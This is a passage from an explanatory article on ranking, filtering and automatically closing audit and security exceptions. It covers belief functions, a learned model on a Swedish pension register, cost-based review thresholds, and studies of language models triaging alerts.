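An invoice can't be both faulty and sound, so the rule discards the 0.24 and divides the other three figures by the 0.76 that remains. Support for "fault" falls from 0.8 to about 0.74, support for "no fault" is about 0.08, and about 0.18 stays uncommitted.

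Dempster's rule double-counts evidence when expert rules overlap. If the company enters the same expert rule twice under different names, two beliefs of 0.6 combine to 0.84, although the auditor has learned nothing new.

The calculation also leaves out the base rate, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that 74% of such invoices are faulty, and the ranking can be wrong too. *An Introduction to Evidential Reasoning for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Srivastava, 2010) presents belief functions alongside the Bayesian approach, which starts from the base rate. The two approaches can rank exceptions differently. Suppose a third rule, with a precision of 30%, is added to the two independent rules above, which each have a precision of 4.3%. If an auditor used these precisions as beliefs, a record that breaks the first two rules would score 0.084 and one that breaks only the third would score 0.3.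 The second record would rank higher, although the Bayesian calculation gives the first a 67% chance of being faulty. The 4.3% for each rule is low mainly because faults are rare, and combining the two figures as beliefs counts that rarity twice.

Auditors can avoid this mistake by basing each belief on the strength of the evidence instead of the rule's precision. They still need a way to estimate that strength, and a number such as 0.6 can look more exact than the opinion behind it.

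### Learning from the reviews

The most useful part of Li, Chan and Kogan's system may be that it uses auditors' findings from investigating the top-ranked exceptions to revise its confidence in each rule. It does so by back-propagation, a method familiar from neural networks that works out how much each input contributed to an error and adjusts the inputs accordingly.

In a simplified version, the invoice that broke the rules with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5 scored 0.8. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong with it, the score should have been 0. With an invented learning rate of 0.1, one correction would lower the beliefs to 0.56 and about 0.47, and the next invoice that broke both rules would score about 0.77. After many reviews that found nothing wrong, a poor rule would move down the list without anyone switching it off.

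Tojiboyev reports that the system also produced 30 new rules by applying RIPPER, an algorithm that learns if-then rules from examples, to faults that investigations had confirmed. Companies should test such rules before using them. If each flagged 0.1% of sound records, 30 of them would add about 30,000 false exceptions per million records. Reviewers stop at the same point in a ranked list regardless of its length, so they can avoid some of these exceptions, but only if the exceptions rank low.

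Learning from reviews becomes less reliable over time if reviewers investigate only the exceptions at the top of the list. A rule that starts with too low a belief rarely gets there, so nobody investigates its exceptions and the system never corrects the belief. A company can prevent this by reserving some reviews, perhaps 100 of every 1,000, for exceptions chosen at random from the rest of the list. Closing true exceptions without investigating them also causes errors, because the system counts each one as evidence against a rule that was right and shows reviewers fewer of that rule's exceptions in future.

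### What the tests compared

Researchers have usually found that ranking works, but the results depend heavily on what they compare it with. Even an unranked list of exceptions contains a far higher share of faults than a random sample of all records, so comparing a ranked list with such a sample overstates the benefit of ranking by including the effect of the rules. A fairer test compares the ranked list with a random selection from the exceptions or, better still, with the exceptions sorted by amount.

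Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used the weaker comparison, traditional sampling, in *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling*. They applied full-population testing to purchase transactions, with software examining every record and auditors following up the suspicious ones. This found problematic transactions more effectively and efficiently than traditional sampling. The result is a good reason for an auditor to stop sampling at random, but it doesn't show how much the ranking step contributes.

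The best figures for ranking itself come from a 2020 study by Rozario and Issa in the internal audit department of a US county, which, like Richmond, was looking for duplicate payments. They adapted Issa's framework, and specialists set the weights. According to Svanberg and colleagues, auditors who followed up only 15% of the suspicious exceptions after ranking could find about four-sevenths or three-quarters of the errors, compared with about 15% if they selected exceptions at random.

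That is a large improvement, though the fractions suggest there were very few errors. If four-sevenths means four out of seven, a random 15% of the exceptions would contain at least four of the errors only about 1% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The county therefore had good reason to rank its exceptions. But the 95% confidence interval for the share found runs from about 18% to 90%, which gave the county little basis for predicting how many duplicates it would catch the following year.

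The evidence for belief functions is harder to interpret. Svanberg and colleagues write that Li, Chan and Kogan used real company data and found that the method prioritised exceptions effectively, and that the learning feature improved it further. In the abstract of the dissertation that contains the framework, Pei Li describes a simulated experiment and concludes more cautiously that the method has potential. Both accounts may be right. Researchers often plant artificial errors in real records because they don't know where the real errors are.

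Planted errors can make a method look better than it is, because the researcher who designs them may make them resemble what the rules are designed to catch. Tojiboyev's own test of learned rules illustrates the problem, although it used relabelled records instead of planted ones. The data were nine months of payroll records from an American non-profit organisation, with no list of known errors. An algorithm picked out 268 unusual payments, another sorted them into 20 clusters, and Tojiboyev labelled 11 of the clusters as misstatements. Tojiboyev then tested whether rules learned from earlier months could find the labelled payments in the following month. About 78% of the exceptions the rules raised were labelled errors, and the rules caught 72% of all the labelled errors.

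Tojiboyev chose this method to see whether the algorithm could find the boundaries of risky regions in the data, and it mostly could. But every "error" in the test was an unusual payment that resembled other unusual payments, which suits this kind of algorithm. A real payroll fraud might not look unusual, for example if an ordinary salary is paid to an employee who doesn't exist.

### From purchases to the general ledger

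The most developed of these methods is multidimensional audit data selection, which came out of a project by Rutgers Business School, the American and Canadian accountants' institutes and eight large accounting firms. No, Lee and colleagues (2019) published the framework in *Multidimensional audit data selection (MADS)*, and Dauksas and No (2016) had presented its steps earlier. Auditors first run general tests on every record to find unusual ones. If the tests flag too many, auditors apply a second set suited to the type of transaction, the industry and their own experience. They then rank the remaining records by suspicion score, using weights from probability estimates, Bayes' rule or their own knowledge. How far down the list they go depends on the risk of the account and the cost of checking.

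Researchers have since tried the method on general ledgers, which record every change to a company's accounts and are used to prepare its financial statements. In *Essays toward the development, implementation, testing, and automation of risk-based full population*, Freiman (2020) first set out seven categories of ledger risk to help auditors choose their tests. Filters based on these categories found irregularities and one case of fraud in a multinational bank's manual ledger entries. At a multinational manufacturer, Freiman worked with external audit partners to rank suspicious entries, and the top-ranked entries formed a sample about as large as a traditional one.

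*Full population testing* (Freiman, Kim and Vasarhelyi, 2022) applied the method to changes in account balances, with advice from practitioners and standard setters. Svanberg and colleagues say this demonstrates that the method can manage exception overload. Finding one fraud and producing a list of manageable length are encouraging, but an auditor could get a list of the same length by drawing exceptions at random, and neither result shows what share of the real faults ranked near the top.

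### Weights that fit one organisation

Svanberg and colleagues object to the whole approach, partly because the weights suit the organisation that set them. Issa's ranking and Li, Chan and Kogan's may have worked because the rules happened to fit the data. Another company might lack auditors who can identify the right warning signs, or the time to build the system with its developers. Rozario and Issa's success likewise depended on the county's specialists knowing what a duplicate payment looks like.

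This is a fair warning against copying another organisation's weights, but a weaker objection to ranking itself, because a company can measure each rule's precision from its own reviews and replace the experts' guesses within a few months. If a company doesn't know which of its rules are most often right, its reviewers are already choosing exceptions on some other basis.

Another objection is that layers become hard to explain. With simple weights, a reviewer can see that an invoice scored 8 because it had no second approval and a new supplier. Svanberg and colleagues agree that auditors may find such weights easier to interpret than belief functions, especially once a learning feature has revised the beliefs many times. Reviewers can't tell what to look for from a score such as 0.74, so a company that uses belief functions should also show which rules the record broke and how much each contributed.

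Svanberg and colleagues' main complaint is that auditors cannot easily control how many exceptions the rules produce, especially when changes to several rules interact. Ranking the exceptions largely solves this problem, because reviewers can stop after 500 or 1,000. But they can't tell from the ranking how many faults lie further down, and ties make the stopping point partly arbitrary. Svanberg and colleagues prefer probabilities that a model learns from past errors, but accept that rules remain suitable where there are fewer than about 500 exceptions, the patterns are simple, regulations require explicit criteria, or the organisation has too few past errors to learn from. A small audit department may meet all four conditions.

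### Faults that no rule flagged

Even a perfect ranking can only reorder the exceptions that the rules have found. In the example of a million records, the rules miss 100 of the 1,000 faults, so those 100 never appear on the list. Each further layer can lose more. Suppose the general tests in a multidimensional selection keep 90% of the faults, the second set of tests keeps 90% of those, and reviewers reach 70% of the remaining faults before they stop. The reviewers then find about 57% of the original faults.

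Tojiboyev gives three reasons why rules miss a fault. The data may lack the field that would reveal it, in which case no ranking or learning method can help until the company collects more data. Nobody may have thought to write a rule for the fault. Or a suitable rule may exist, but its threshold is too high or its weight too low. Li, Chan and Kogan's learning feature can correct the weights, but Tojiboyev points out that it learns from exceptions that existing rules caught, so it may contribute little about risks that those rules don't cover.

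The proposed solution is to run a separate search for unusual records, have auditors investigate some of them, and turn the confirmed faults into new rules. *Outlier Detection in Auditing* takes a similar approach to ledger data, because suspicion scores depend on auditors foreseeing each risk. Both approaches compete with the ranked list for reviewers' time. Tojiboyev describes this as a trade-off between using auditors' existing knowledge and learning something new. A department must spend some time on unusual records to discover new risks, but spending too much will make it neglect known ones.

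Dauksas and No include an optional step in which auditors sample and investigate the records that the earlier steps passed over. If the remaining risk is low enough, they need not follow up the rest. At least part of the sample should be random, because auditors who choose it by suspicion score alone will favour the kinds of fault that the system already recognises and may again miss the others.

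The check matters because a full-population test can sound more conclusive than it is. *Full Population Testing* claims in its abstract that the method has the advantage of identifying the exact portion of the ledger that is free of error "with respect to the auditors' tests". An entry can pass every test and still be wrong. Richmond's auditors warned that the city may have made duplicate payments that their two rules did not identify. Neither rule, for example, would flag a supplier's invoice that staff entered twice with different invoice dates and slightly different invoice numbers.

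## Ranking exceptions with learned probabilities

A company that has kept enough dispositions can train a statistical model on them instead of relying on expert weights. Each training example consists of a past record's fields (amount, supplier, approver and so on) and a label for whether a reviewer found a fault. Training identifies combinations of fields that are more common among the faults. The model then estimates the probability that each new record is faulty, and the company picks a threshold below which nobody reviews the record.

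### The Swedish pension register

Svanberg and colleagues tried this at SPV, the agency that administers pensions for Swedish government employees. Employers must tell SPV when someone leaves a job, but some don't, so people can stay on the register as employees for years afterwards. SPV has too few auditors to look for these errors by hand.

The researchers had records of 131,039 people, with more than 130 indicators for each. SPV's internal audit expert labelled 6,538 of the records (5.0%) as errors because someone had later added or removed a termination date. The researchers trained an XGBoost model, which builds many small decision trees. One tree might raise or lower a record's score depending on who the employer is and whether the salary is above a certain level. Each new tree is trained to correct the mistakes left by the earlier ones, and the software converts the total score into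 a probability. The researchers split the data into ten parts, trained the model on nine and scored the tenth, and repeated this for every part, so that they never tested the model on records it had learned from.

The table gives the published precision and recall at each threshold, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column shows what share of the records added at each step down the table are errors.

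| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Records flagged | Labelled errors found | Errors among records added |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1,612 | 1,177 | 73% |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1,900 | 1,310 | 46% |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 2,310 | 1,500 | 47% |
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 2,880 | 1,700 | 35% |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 3,580 | 1,900 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 4,870 | 2,290 | 30% |
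| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 9,260 | 3,330 | 24% |
| 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 13,080 | 4,050 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 17,600 | 4,580 | 12% |

At the usual probability threshold of 0.50, most flags are correct, but the auditors miss 82% of the labelled errors. At a threshold of 0.10, they find 70% of the errors but have to check about 17,600 records. Of these flags, 26% are correct, about five times the share in a random sample of records.

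Some of the paper's other figures are wrong. At the 0.10 threshold, it reports an f1 score of 0.28, but this score combines precision and recall, and the reported precision of 0.26 and recall of 0.70 give 0.38. The precision and recall are probably right, because they agree with an average that the paper gives in the same place. The accuracy at that threshold should be 0.89, not 0.96, though accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. One sentence also describes the 0.50 threshold as identifying 73% of errors, when it identifies 18%.

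The researchers did not run a set of rules on the same register, so they showed that the model beats random selection but not that it beats a well-weighted suspicion score. Learned scores sometimes do worse than very simple ones. *CT0* (2026) tested a model for security data on 47,064 groups of alerts, with time to review about a quarter of them. The learned ranking kept 6.0% of the groups that belonged to attacks. Ranking the groups by number of alerts kept 42.4%, and picking them at random would have kept about 25%.

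### When a review is worth its cost

A review costs money whether or not it finds a fault, and avoids a loss only if it finds one. The expected gain is therefore:

```
gain = probability of a fault × loss avoided − cost of the review
```

The gain is positive when the probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss. If a review costs $50 and catching a fault avoids a loss of $500, reviewers should check every record with a probability above 10%. SPV's auditors would then use the 0.10 threshold. The last 4,520 records they added would cost $226,000 to review and avoid losses of about $265,000. Below that threshold, only 1.7% of records are labelled errors, so a $50 review would avoid about $9 on average. (Svanberg and colleagues had no figures for SPV's costs or losses, so the dollar amounts are invented.)

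The loss avoided is only what the review prevents. If an employer would have corrected a pension record a year later anyway, the review prevents one year of wrong payments. Because losses differ from record to record, reviewers should rank records by probability times loss. A payment with a 2% chance of a $40,000 loss should come before one with a 60% chance of a $500 loss.

A manager who looks only at average precision can set the threshold too low. Suppose a review at SPV cost $100, so that a record needed a probability above 20% to be worth checking. The 17,600 records above 0.10 have an average precision of 26%, and reviewing them all would gain about $530,000. Reviewing only those above 0.20 would gain about $740,000, because the other 8,340 reviews would cost $834,000 and avoid only $625,000 in losses. The highest-scoring records keep the average above 20% despite this loss. The manager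 needs the yield of the last records added, which is in the right-hand column of the table.

### Checking the probabilities

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the records scored 0.10 are faulty, about 30% of those scored 0.30, and so on. If only 3% of the records scored 0.10 are faulty, a $50 review of one avoids an expected loss of $15. A badly calibrated model can still rank the records correctly, so a company that only wants to review the top 500 may never notice the problem.

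Because faults are rare, developers often train a model on equal numbers of faulty and sound records, which leaves its probabilities miscalibrated. If faults make up 5% of the real data, a record with a true probability of 10% gets a score of about 68%. The developers can correct for this if they know the base rate.

To test calibration, a company groups reviewed records by score and compares each group's average score with its share of faults. SPV's published figures allow a rough version of this test. Records that scored between 0.10 and 0.15 were labelled errors 12% of the time, those between 0.15 and 0.20 19% of the time, and those between 0.20 and 0.25 24% of the time. The higher groups are smaller, and their scores match their error rates less closely, partly because the published ratios have only two decimal places. Overall, the model seems well calibrated, at least for predicting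 the labels.

### Cut-offs and caps

Svanberg and colleagues compare their threshold to the volume control on a car radio and claim that rules offer no such control, even with belief functions. But any ranked list allows a cut-off, including the one that the county auditors in Rozario and Issa's study made with expert weights.

The county had only seven errors among 6,980 payments, while guidance from Svanberg and colleagues calls for at least 1,000 labelled errors. Yet they also write that the county would clearly have been better off with learned probabilities.

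A fixed threshold doesn't limit the number of exceptions either. If twice as many records at SPV scored above 0.25 next year, the auditors would have twice as many to check. If they then raised the threshold to keep the count at 4,870, they would be applying a cap, as U.S. Bank did when it chose score thresholds to reproduce its old limit of 500 alerts. A cap does more harm as the organisation grows. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company's network and measured the share of attacks that analysts could find while tolerating ten false positives a day. That share halved when the network grew tenfold.

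Staff time is limited, so most organisations will have a cut-off that depends on it. Calibrated probabilities make that cut-off easier to defend because the organisation can estimate what it leaves out. Suppose SPV's auditors have time for 1,612 reviews at $50 each, and each missed error costs $500. Their capacity puts the cut-off at 0.50, and the cost rule puts it at 0.10. About 16,000 records containing 3,400 labelled errors fall between the two. Reviewing these records would cost $800,000 and avoid $1.7 million in losses.

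The auditors can take these figures to whoever sets the budget, who must then either pay for more reviews or state in writing that the agency accepts the loss. They should keep reporting the gap against the cost-based threshold so that its growth is visible when volume rises. Because the estimate depends on the model's accuracy, they also need to review a random sample of the records in the gap. U.S. Bank had such samples and kept its caps anyway, so the results have to reach someone who is obliged to act on them.

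### Labels exist only for cases someone checked

SPV's labels include only errors that somebody noticed and corrected, which Svanberg and colleagues think are probably a fraction of the real errors. Some of the 435 false positives at the 0.50 threshold may therefore be real errors that nobody has found, in which case precision is higher than 73%. The 18% recall also covers only these noticed errors. Recall for the rest may be much lower, because the model had no examples of them.

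Biased labels can also make careless employers look reliable. The researchers used SHAP, a method that measures how much each field raised or lowered a record's score. They found that working for one authority lowered the score and working for another raised it, and concluded that the first authority reports reliably and the second has poor data. But a record counts as an error only if someone corrected it, so an authority that never checks its records would also have few labelled errors and get low scores. Auditors who review only the top of the list would never correct this mistake, just as they would never correct a rule whose weight starts too low.

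SHAP can't separate these explanations, because it shows how each input contributed to a score, not what caused the errors. To separate them, the auditors would have to check a random sample from each authority. Tax agencies face the same problem. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studies how the US Internal Revenue Service could choose audits that recover the most money and still learn about taxpayers in general. The agency already audits a random sample of tax returns, but it samples some groups more heavily than others, so analysts have to weight the results before drawing conclusions about all taxpayers.

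### Rare faults and changing behaviour

Svanberg and colleagues advise organisations to use their method only when they have at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and to avoid it below 0.5%. They put the usual rate of fraud below 0.01%. At that rate, a company would need more than 10 million records to have 1,000 frauds, and its investigators would need to have found them all.

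The earlier example of a million records with 1,000 faults also fails this test, since its error rate is 0.1%. The company could instead train the model only on its exceptions. Its rules flag 20,880 records, of which 900 (4.3%) are faulty, close to the rate at SPV. Two such batches would supply enough labelled faults. Rules and learned probabilities work well together here because the rules concentrate the faults and the model ranks what they flag. But the model can't find faults that no rule flagged.

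A model also goes out of date when people change their behaviour. The SPV researchers treated the register as a snapshot and did not test the model on later records. Their ten parts mixed records from the same period, so the model may have learned patterns that will not last. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, warn that such random splits inflate results in security because they reveal future attacks to the model during training. It would be fairer to train the model on older records and test it on newer ones.

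New kinds of fault are even harder to detect. Canale's complete detection system found 61% of the attacks in three simulated networks and 57% in three more, but only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had left out when tuning it. A company that changes its payroll software or starts buying from abroad should expect its model to get worse and check the precision of each score group about once a month.

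### Choosing which cases to label

Reviewers' time limits the number of labels, so it matters which records they check. In active learning, the software picks the cases whose labels would improve the model most, usually those with the least certain predictions. A label for a record that scores 0.45 is more informative than one for a record that scores 0.02, which is almost certainly sound.

Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, designed a framework for auditors in which software compares each transaction with the expected steps of the business process, such as an order, an approval, a delivery and a payment. The software then classifies the deviations as acceptable or not, but may leave some undecided. An auditor decides those cases, and the software learns from the answers.

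Reviewing records to train the model can take time away from finding faults, because the records with the highest fault scores improve the model least. The conflict is small when faults are rare, because few records score above 0.50 and the uncertain ones are already near the top of the list. However, active learning would rarely select the records of an employer that never corrects them, because the model gives them a very low probability of being faulty, so some labels still have to come from a random sample.

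### Turning confirmed cases into rules

A company can also use an algorithm to learn new rules from confirmed cases. For example, a learned rule might flag overtime above a certain amount combined with a low salary. Auditors and regulators can read these rules.

Tojiboyev allowed each rule in the payroll test at most three conditions so that auditors could understand it. A rule also had to cover at least three labelled errors and could not cover more sound records than errors. The algorithm ran again every month on up to six months of data, so it could adjust a rule's limit as payments changed. For example, one rule flagged tuition payments above $75 at first and above about $69 by the end. This could help a company avoid the outdated limits that cause many false positives.

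The rules varied in quality. Of the tuition rule's 45 flags, 44 were correct, while another rule raised only three flags in the whole test, one of them correct. Although the labels were artificial, this variation suggests that a company should track each induced rule's results and drop the rules that seldom fire or are seldom correct.

### Automatic closure at Sophos

The best field evidence comes from the security firm Sophos, which monitors other companies' networks. Turcotte and colleagues trained a model on its analysts' decisions to investigate or close each alert. The most useful predictor was how often analysts had recently investigated the same type of alert for the same client. The software recalculates these rates over the past day, week and month, so its scores follow changes in the analysts' decisions without constant retraining.

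Sophos lets its system automatically close alerts that score below a threshold. Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. The researchers put its false negative rate, the share of alerts worth investigating that it closed, at 1.36%, or less than one alert per client per week. For all but two of these wrongly closed alerts, the same security event had also set off other alerts. Sophos set the threshold based on an acceptable false negative rate, not on staff capacity.

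The company can measure that rate because human analysts review a sample of the alerts that the system would have closed. The sample covers every type of alert equally, including rare ones, and also provides new labels. When the researchers retrain the model, they leave out the alerts it closed so that it does not learn from its own decisions.

Both the model and the measurement depend on the analysts' judgement. If tired analysts dismiss a type of alert without looking, the system learns to close more of them. If they are equally careless with the sample, the measured false negative rate will be too low. Sophos could guard against this by giving part of the sample to a second analyst who can't see the first one's decision.

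### Language models that review alerts

Large language models can read an alert's text, search for related records and explain their conclusions, so companies have begun to test them as reviewers. In some systems the model only assists. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A statistical model picks the accounts and a language model writes an explanation for the analyst. In live use, 61% of alerts from the old rules led to something, compared with more than 89% of those from the new system. Analysts said the explanations drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. The figures measure precision, not how many mules either system missed.

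A model that closes alerts can do more harm, because nobody may look at them again. In sanctions screening, banks compare customers' names with lists of people they must not serve, and analysts clear the many accidental matches. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested the matching step on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. Language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional software and found 11% more true matches. The models were also more than 10,000 times slower, so the researchers suggest using them only for uncertain pairs.

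*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested language models on the analysts' step. Three models that a bank can run on its own computers applied a written policy to alerts about 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom were sanctioned people, often with their names spelled differently. The models wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the sanctioned people who had set off an alert. The best model sent 7 innocent customers on for further investigation, while a simple rule that compared dates of birth sent 298.

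At first the models looked about as safe as the rule. Huyut then found that the birth dates of 21 sanctioned customers were off by more than the policy allowed, so the rule had correctly cleared them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, and the test no longer showed that the models were within two percentage points of the rule. Huyut recommends a fixed date check before any model and a human review of every doubtful name. The alerting software was a bigger problem than the models, since it missed 31% of sanctioned people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings.

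Language models have done much worse on some security alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. They had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, review 1,247 alerts using five common methods and let it search the network records before deciding. Depending on the method, the model wrongly dismissed 40.4% to 70.2% of the alerts from the attack.

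One reason was that the model treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When none of its searches returned anything, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, but the researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, nearly all of which came from two kinds of scanning, so it may do less well on others.

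Newer models did better in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026). GPT-5 recognised 48 of 50 true alerts and all 50 false ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 true alerts but missed one of five in a second test. In Canale's simulation, though, language models from 2026 removed about 90% of the false positives they received but also closed 31% to 44% of the attack cases. A stricter policy, which allowed a model to close only lower-risk alerts and only if it was at least 90% confident, kept about a third of those cases open. Sending the riskiest alerts directly to analysts worked better. The model then closed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated networks, but closed four in the next three.

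| Test | Alerts | True alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---:|
| Turcotte and colleagues (not a language model) | Live security alerts | 1.36% |
| Huyut, three models | Invented bank customers | 1.5–2.2% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, redesigned system | Replayed attack | 3.1% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 | 100 test alerts | 4% |
| Canale, model without a policy | Simulated network | 31–44% |
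| Tsegai and colleagues, five common methods | Replayed attack | 40.4–70.2% |

The choice of model explains some of this range, but the task probably matters too. Huyut's models were given the customer's details, the sanctions entry and the policy, while Tsegai and colleagues' model had to determine what to look for and when to stop. Reviewing most invoice exceptions is closer to the second task, since the reviewer may need to find a purchase order or phone a buyer. None of these studies tested language models on audit exceptions.

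None of the tests of language models that close alerts used live alerts either. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey with 87 core studies, concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than tests of them in real operations. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) points out that the confidentiality of customer data makes public comparisons difficult in banking. A company therefore has to measure the miss rate on its own exceptions.

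Reviewers can't tell how many true exceptions a model has wrongly closed by looking only at the exceptions that remain. Suppose a language model removes 90% of the false positives from the 20,880 exceptions in the earlier example. If it also wrongly closes 2% of the 900 true exceptions, reviewers are left with 2,880 exceptions, 31% of them true. If it wrongly closes 40%, they are left with 2,538, 21% of them true. Both percentages are well above the original 4.3%, and the worse model leaves fewer exceptions to review.

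Each model closes about 18,000 exceptions, of which 18 are true for the better model and 360 for the worse one. A random sample of 300 closed exceptions, which would take 75 hours to review, should contain about six true ones if the model misses 40% of all true exceptions, and probably none if it misses 2%. But finding none in the sample only shows that the model misses less than about 20%. To show that it misses less than 5%, the company would need to review about 1,200 closed exceptions and find no true ones. That would take 300 hours, far less than the 4,500 hours saved by closing all 18,000.

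## Reducing exceptions at their source and documenting follow-up

Ranking exceptions or closing them automatically doesn't fix what caused them, so the same wrong price or late approval can reappear in the next run. Fixing the cause is often better. A company also needs a record of what reviewers did with the remaining exceptions. Without that record, it can't tell whether reviewers investigated the exceptions or just closed them, or which cause to fix next.

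### One repair for 400 exceptions

Suppose a contract sets the price of a part at $14.20, but a clerk types $12.40 into the supplier's record. A rule flags every invoice with a unit price more than 5% above the recorded one. By the time anyone looks for a pattern, the rule has raised an exception for each of the supplier's 400 invoices. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them one by one takes 100 hours.

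A reviewer who sorts the list by supplier and by the size of the difference sees that 388 invoices exceed the recorded price by exactly $1.80. The reviewer looks up the contract, corrects the record and reruns the rule, and those 388 exceptions disappear. The supplier charged $15.90 on the other 12 invoices, still 12% above the correct price. Checking those 12 takes three hours, so the whole job takes perhaps four.

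The rerun makes the shortcut safe. If the reviewer had closed all 400 exceptions with the note "wrong price in supplier record", the 12 overcharges would have been closed too.

Correcting one record doesn't prevent the next typing error. The IIA advises auditors to look for the root cause in how a control is designed, how people carry it out, or both. Here the design is weak because nobody checks the prices that clerks enter. Checking those prices would prevent future batches of exceptions and catch errors that don't trigger any. If the clerk had typed $24.10, for example, the supplier could have charged $24 for each part without breaking the rule.

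To find shared causes, a company can count its exceptions by rule, supplier and employee and start with the largest groups. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a guide for plant operators, reports that 10 to 20 measuring points commonly produce most of an industrial plant's alarms, sometimes as many as 80%. Exceptions in accounting data may be more spread out, but the count takes only minutes.

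### Narrower rules and short delays

Some rules flag far more than anyone needs to see. Koen Klein Tank and Rutger van Hillo of KPMG describe one in Compact (2016), from a consumer goods company that KPMG had helped to introduce continuous monitoring. The company used to review a report of every change to its suppliers' records, including addresses, postcodes and contact names. The new test lists only changes to bank account numbers, which a fraudster could use to divert payments. Narrowing the test and automating the report saved 42 hours of work a year across five business units, worth €1,386.

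The company also rated the new test as less vulnerable to fraud and error, but it based this rating on its own opinion rather than a count of faults found. Ignoring the other changes is also risky, because a new contact name may be the first step towards a false bank account, and a new address matters if the company still posts cheques.

The IIA recommends automating a small number of tests that relate to a control's main aims, rather than every step of an existing audit programme. With fewer tests, there are also fewer rules that flag the same payment.

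Other exceptions can be avoided if the software waits before flagging them. Many plant alarms sound only after a measurement has been out of range for a set time, such as 60 seconds for a temperature. Siemens cites a study in which such delays, combined with other changes to the settings, cut operators' alarms by 45% to 90%. The invoice rule could similarly wait one night before it flags a missing approval. That would remove the exception for the $62,000 invoice, whose second approver entered the approval an hour after the nightly copy. The delay has to be shorter than the time to payment, or the company will learn of a real fault only after it has paid.

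### Alarms on trends

Some exceptions matter mainly when they accumulate. One late approval may mean only that a manager was ill, while a rising number may mean that managers have stopped taking the control seriously. Best and colleagues use Vasarhelyi and Halper's 1991 distinction between metrics, which measure the system, and alarms, which draw attention when, for example, a metric exceeds a standard. Under this approach, the company records every late approval but alerts someone only when the monthly count is unusual.

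Suppose managers approve 2,000 invoices a month and 3% of the approvals are late, an average of 60 a month. If late approvals occur independently, the standard deviation of the monthly count is about 7.6. A common choice is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here is 83 late approvals. While the rate stays at 3%, the company gets about one alarm every 400 months, instead of about 60 exceptions every month.

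If the rate jumps to 5%, there is about a 96% chance of an alarm in the first month. If it creeps up to 3.5%, the alarm takes about 15 months on average. Lowering the limit to 76 cuts that delay to about four months but adds a false alarm every three or four years. That is a good trade for one control, but a company that did the same for 100 controls would have more than two false alarms a month.

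No limit of this kind will catch a single fraudulent payment, so tests for large losses still have to flag individual records.

### Process mining

Process-mining software uses the time-stamped events in a company's systems to rebuild the path that each purchase took. In Jans and Hosseinpour's framework, the normal path has six steps: create the order, sign it, release it, receive the goods, receive the invoice and pay. If the software also grouped purchases by how they deviate from this path, auditors could review a short list of deviation types, such as a missing approval or goods receipt, instead of 10,000 separate deviations.

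Their example of ten orders shows how this works and how it can fail. Orders 3 and 5 took the same path, without a signature or a goods receipt. An auditor might know that purchases below 200 need no signature, so the software checks the amounts. Order 5, for 135, passes, but order 3, for 2,090, needs more investigation. However, the signature rule doesn't explain why the company paid for order 5 with no record that anything arrived. Reviewing a type once is enough only if the explanation covers everything unusual about the path.

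The example also lists two payments for order 4, yet the paper groups this order with three normal ones and scores it as fully conforming. The second payment may be an instalment or an error in the table, but a duplicate payment would look the same. Order 9 also passes, even though its invoice is for more than the order amount, because the comparison covers only the sequence of steps. Jans and Hosseinpour leave amounts to separate tests.

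Some process-mining software instead draws a diagram of the process from the data. To keep the diagram readable, it often leaves out rare paths, which an auditor looking for fraud most needs to see. Jans and Hosseinpour proposed their framework without testing it on a company's data, so how much time it would save is unknown.

### What totals hide

Aggregation cuts the number of exceptions further by testing totals instead of records. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices a day averaging $2,000, and the daily total of about $2 million has a standard deviation of $100,000. A rule that flags only days above $2.3 million will rarely raise an exception. But it will also miss a false invoice for $60,000, which is 30 times the average invoice but adds only 3% to the day's total.

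Whether an error is visible depends on which total is tested. If the false invoice comes from a supplier that normally bills $20,000 a month, it stands out in that supplier's monthly total. Errors that cancel out are harder to find. For example, a $40,000 payment charged to the wrong department leaves the company's total unchanged and shows up only in the departments' own figures. Svanberg and colleagues warn about highly aggregated tests because such tests lose this detail.

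Totals are therefore better used to decide where to look than to replace tests of individual records. Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Design and evaluation of an advanced continuous data level auditing system*, tested a three-layer system on a construction company's journal entries and found that it made auditing more effective and efficient. This supports layered designs, but we can't tell from one company's ledger how much detail another company can safely lose.

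### The industrial alarm standard

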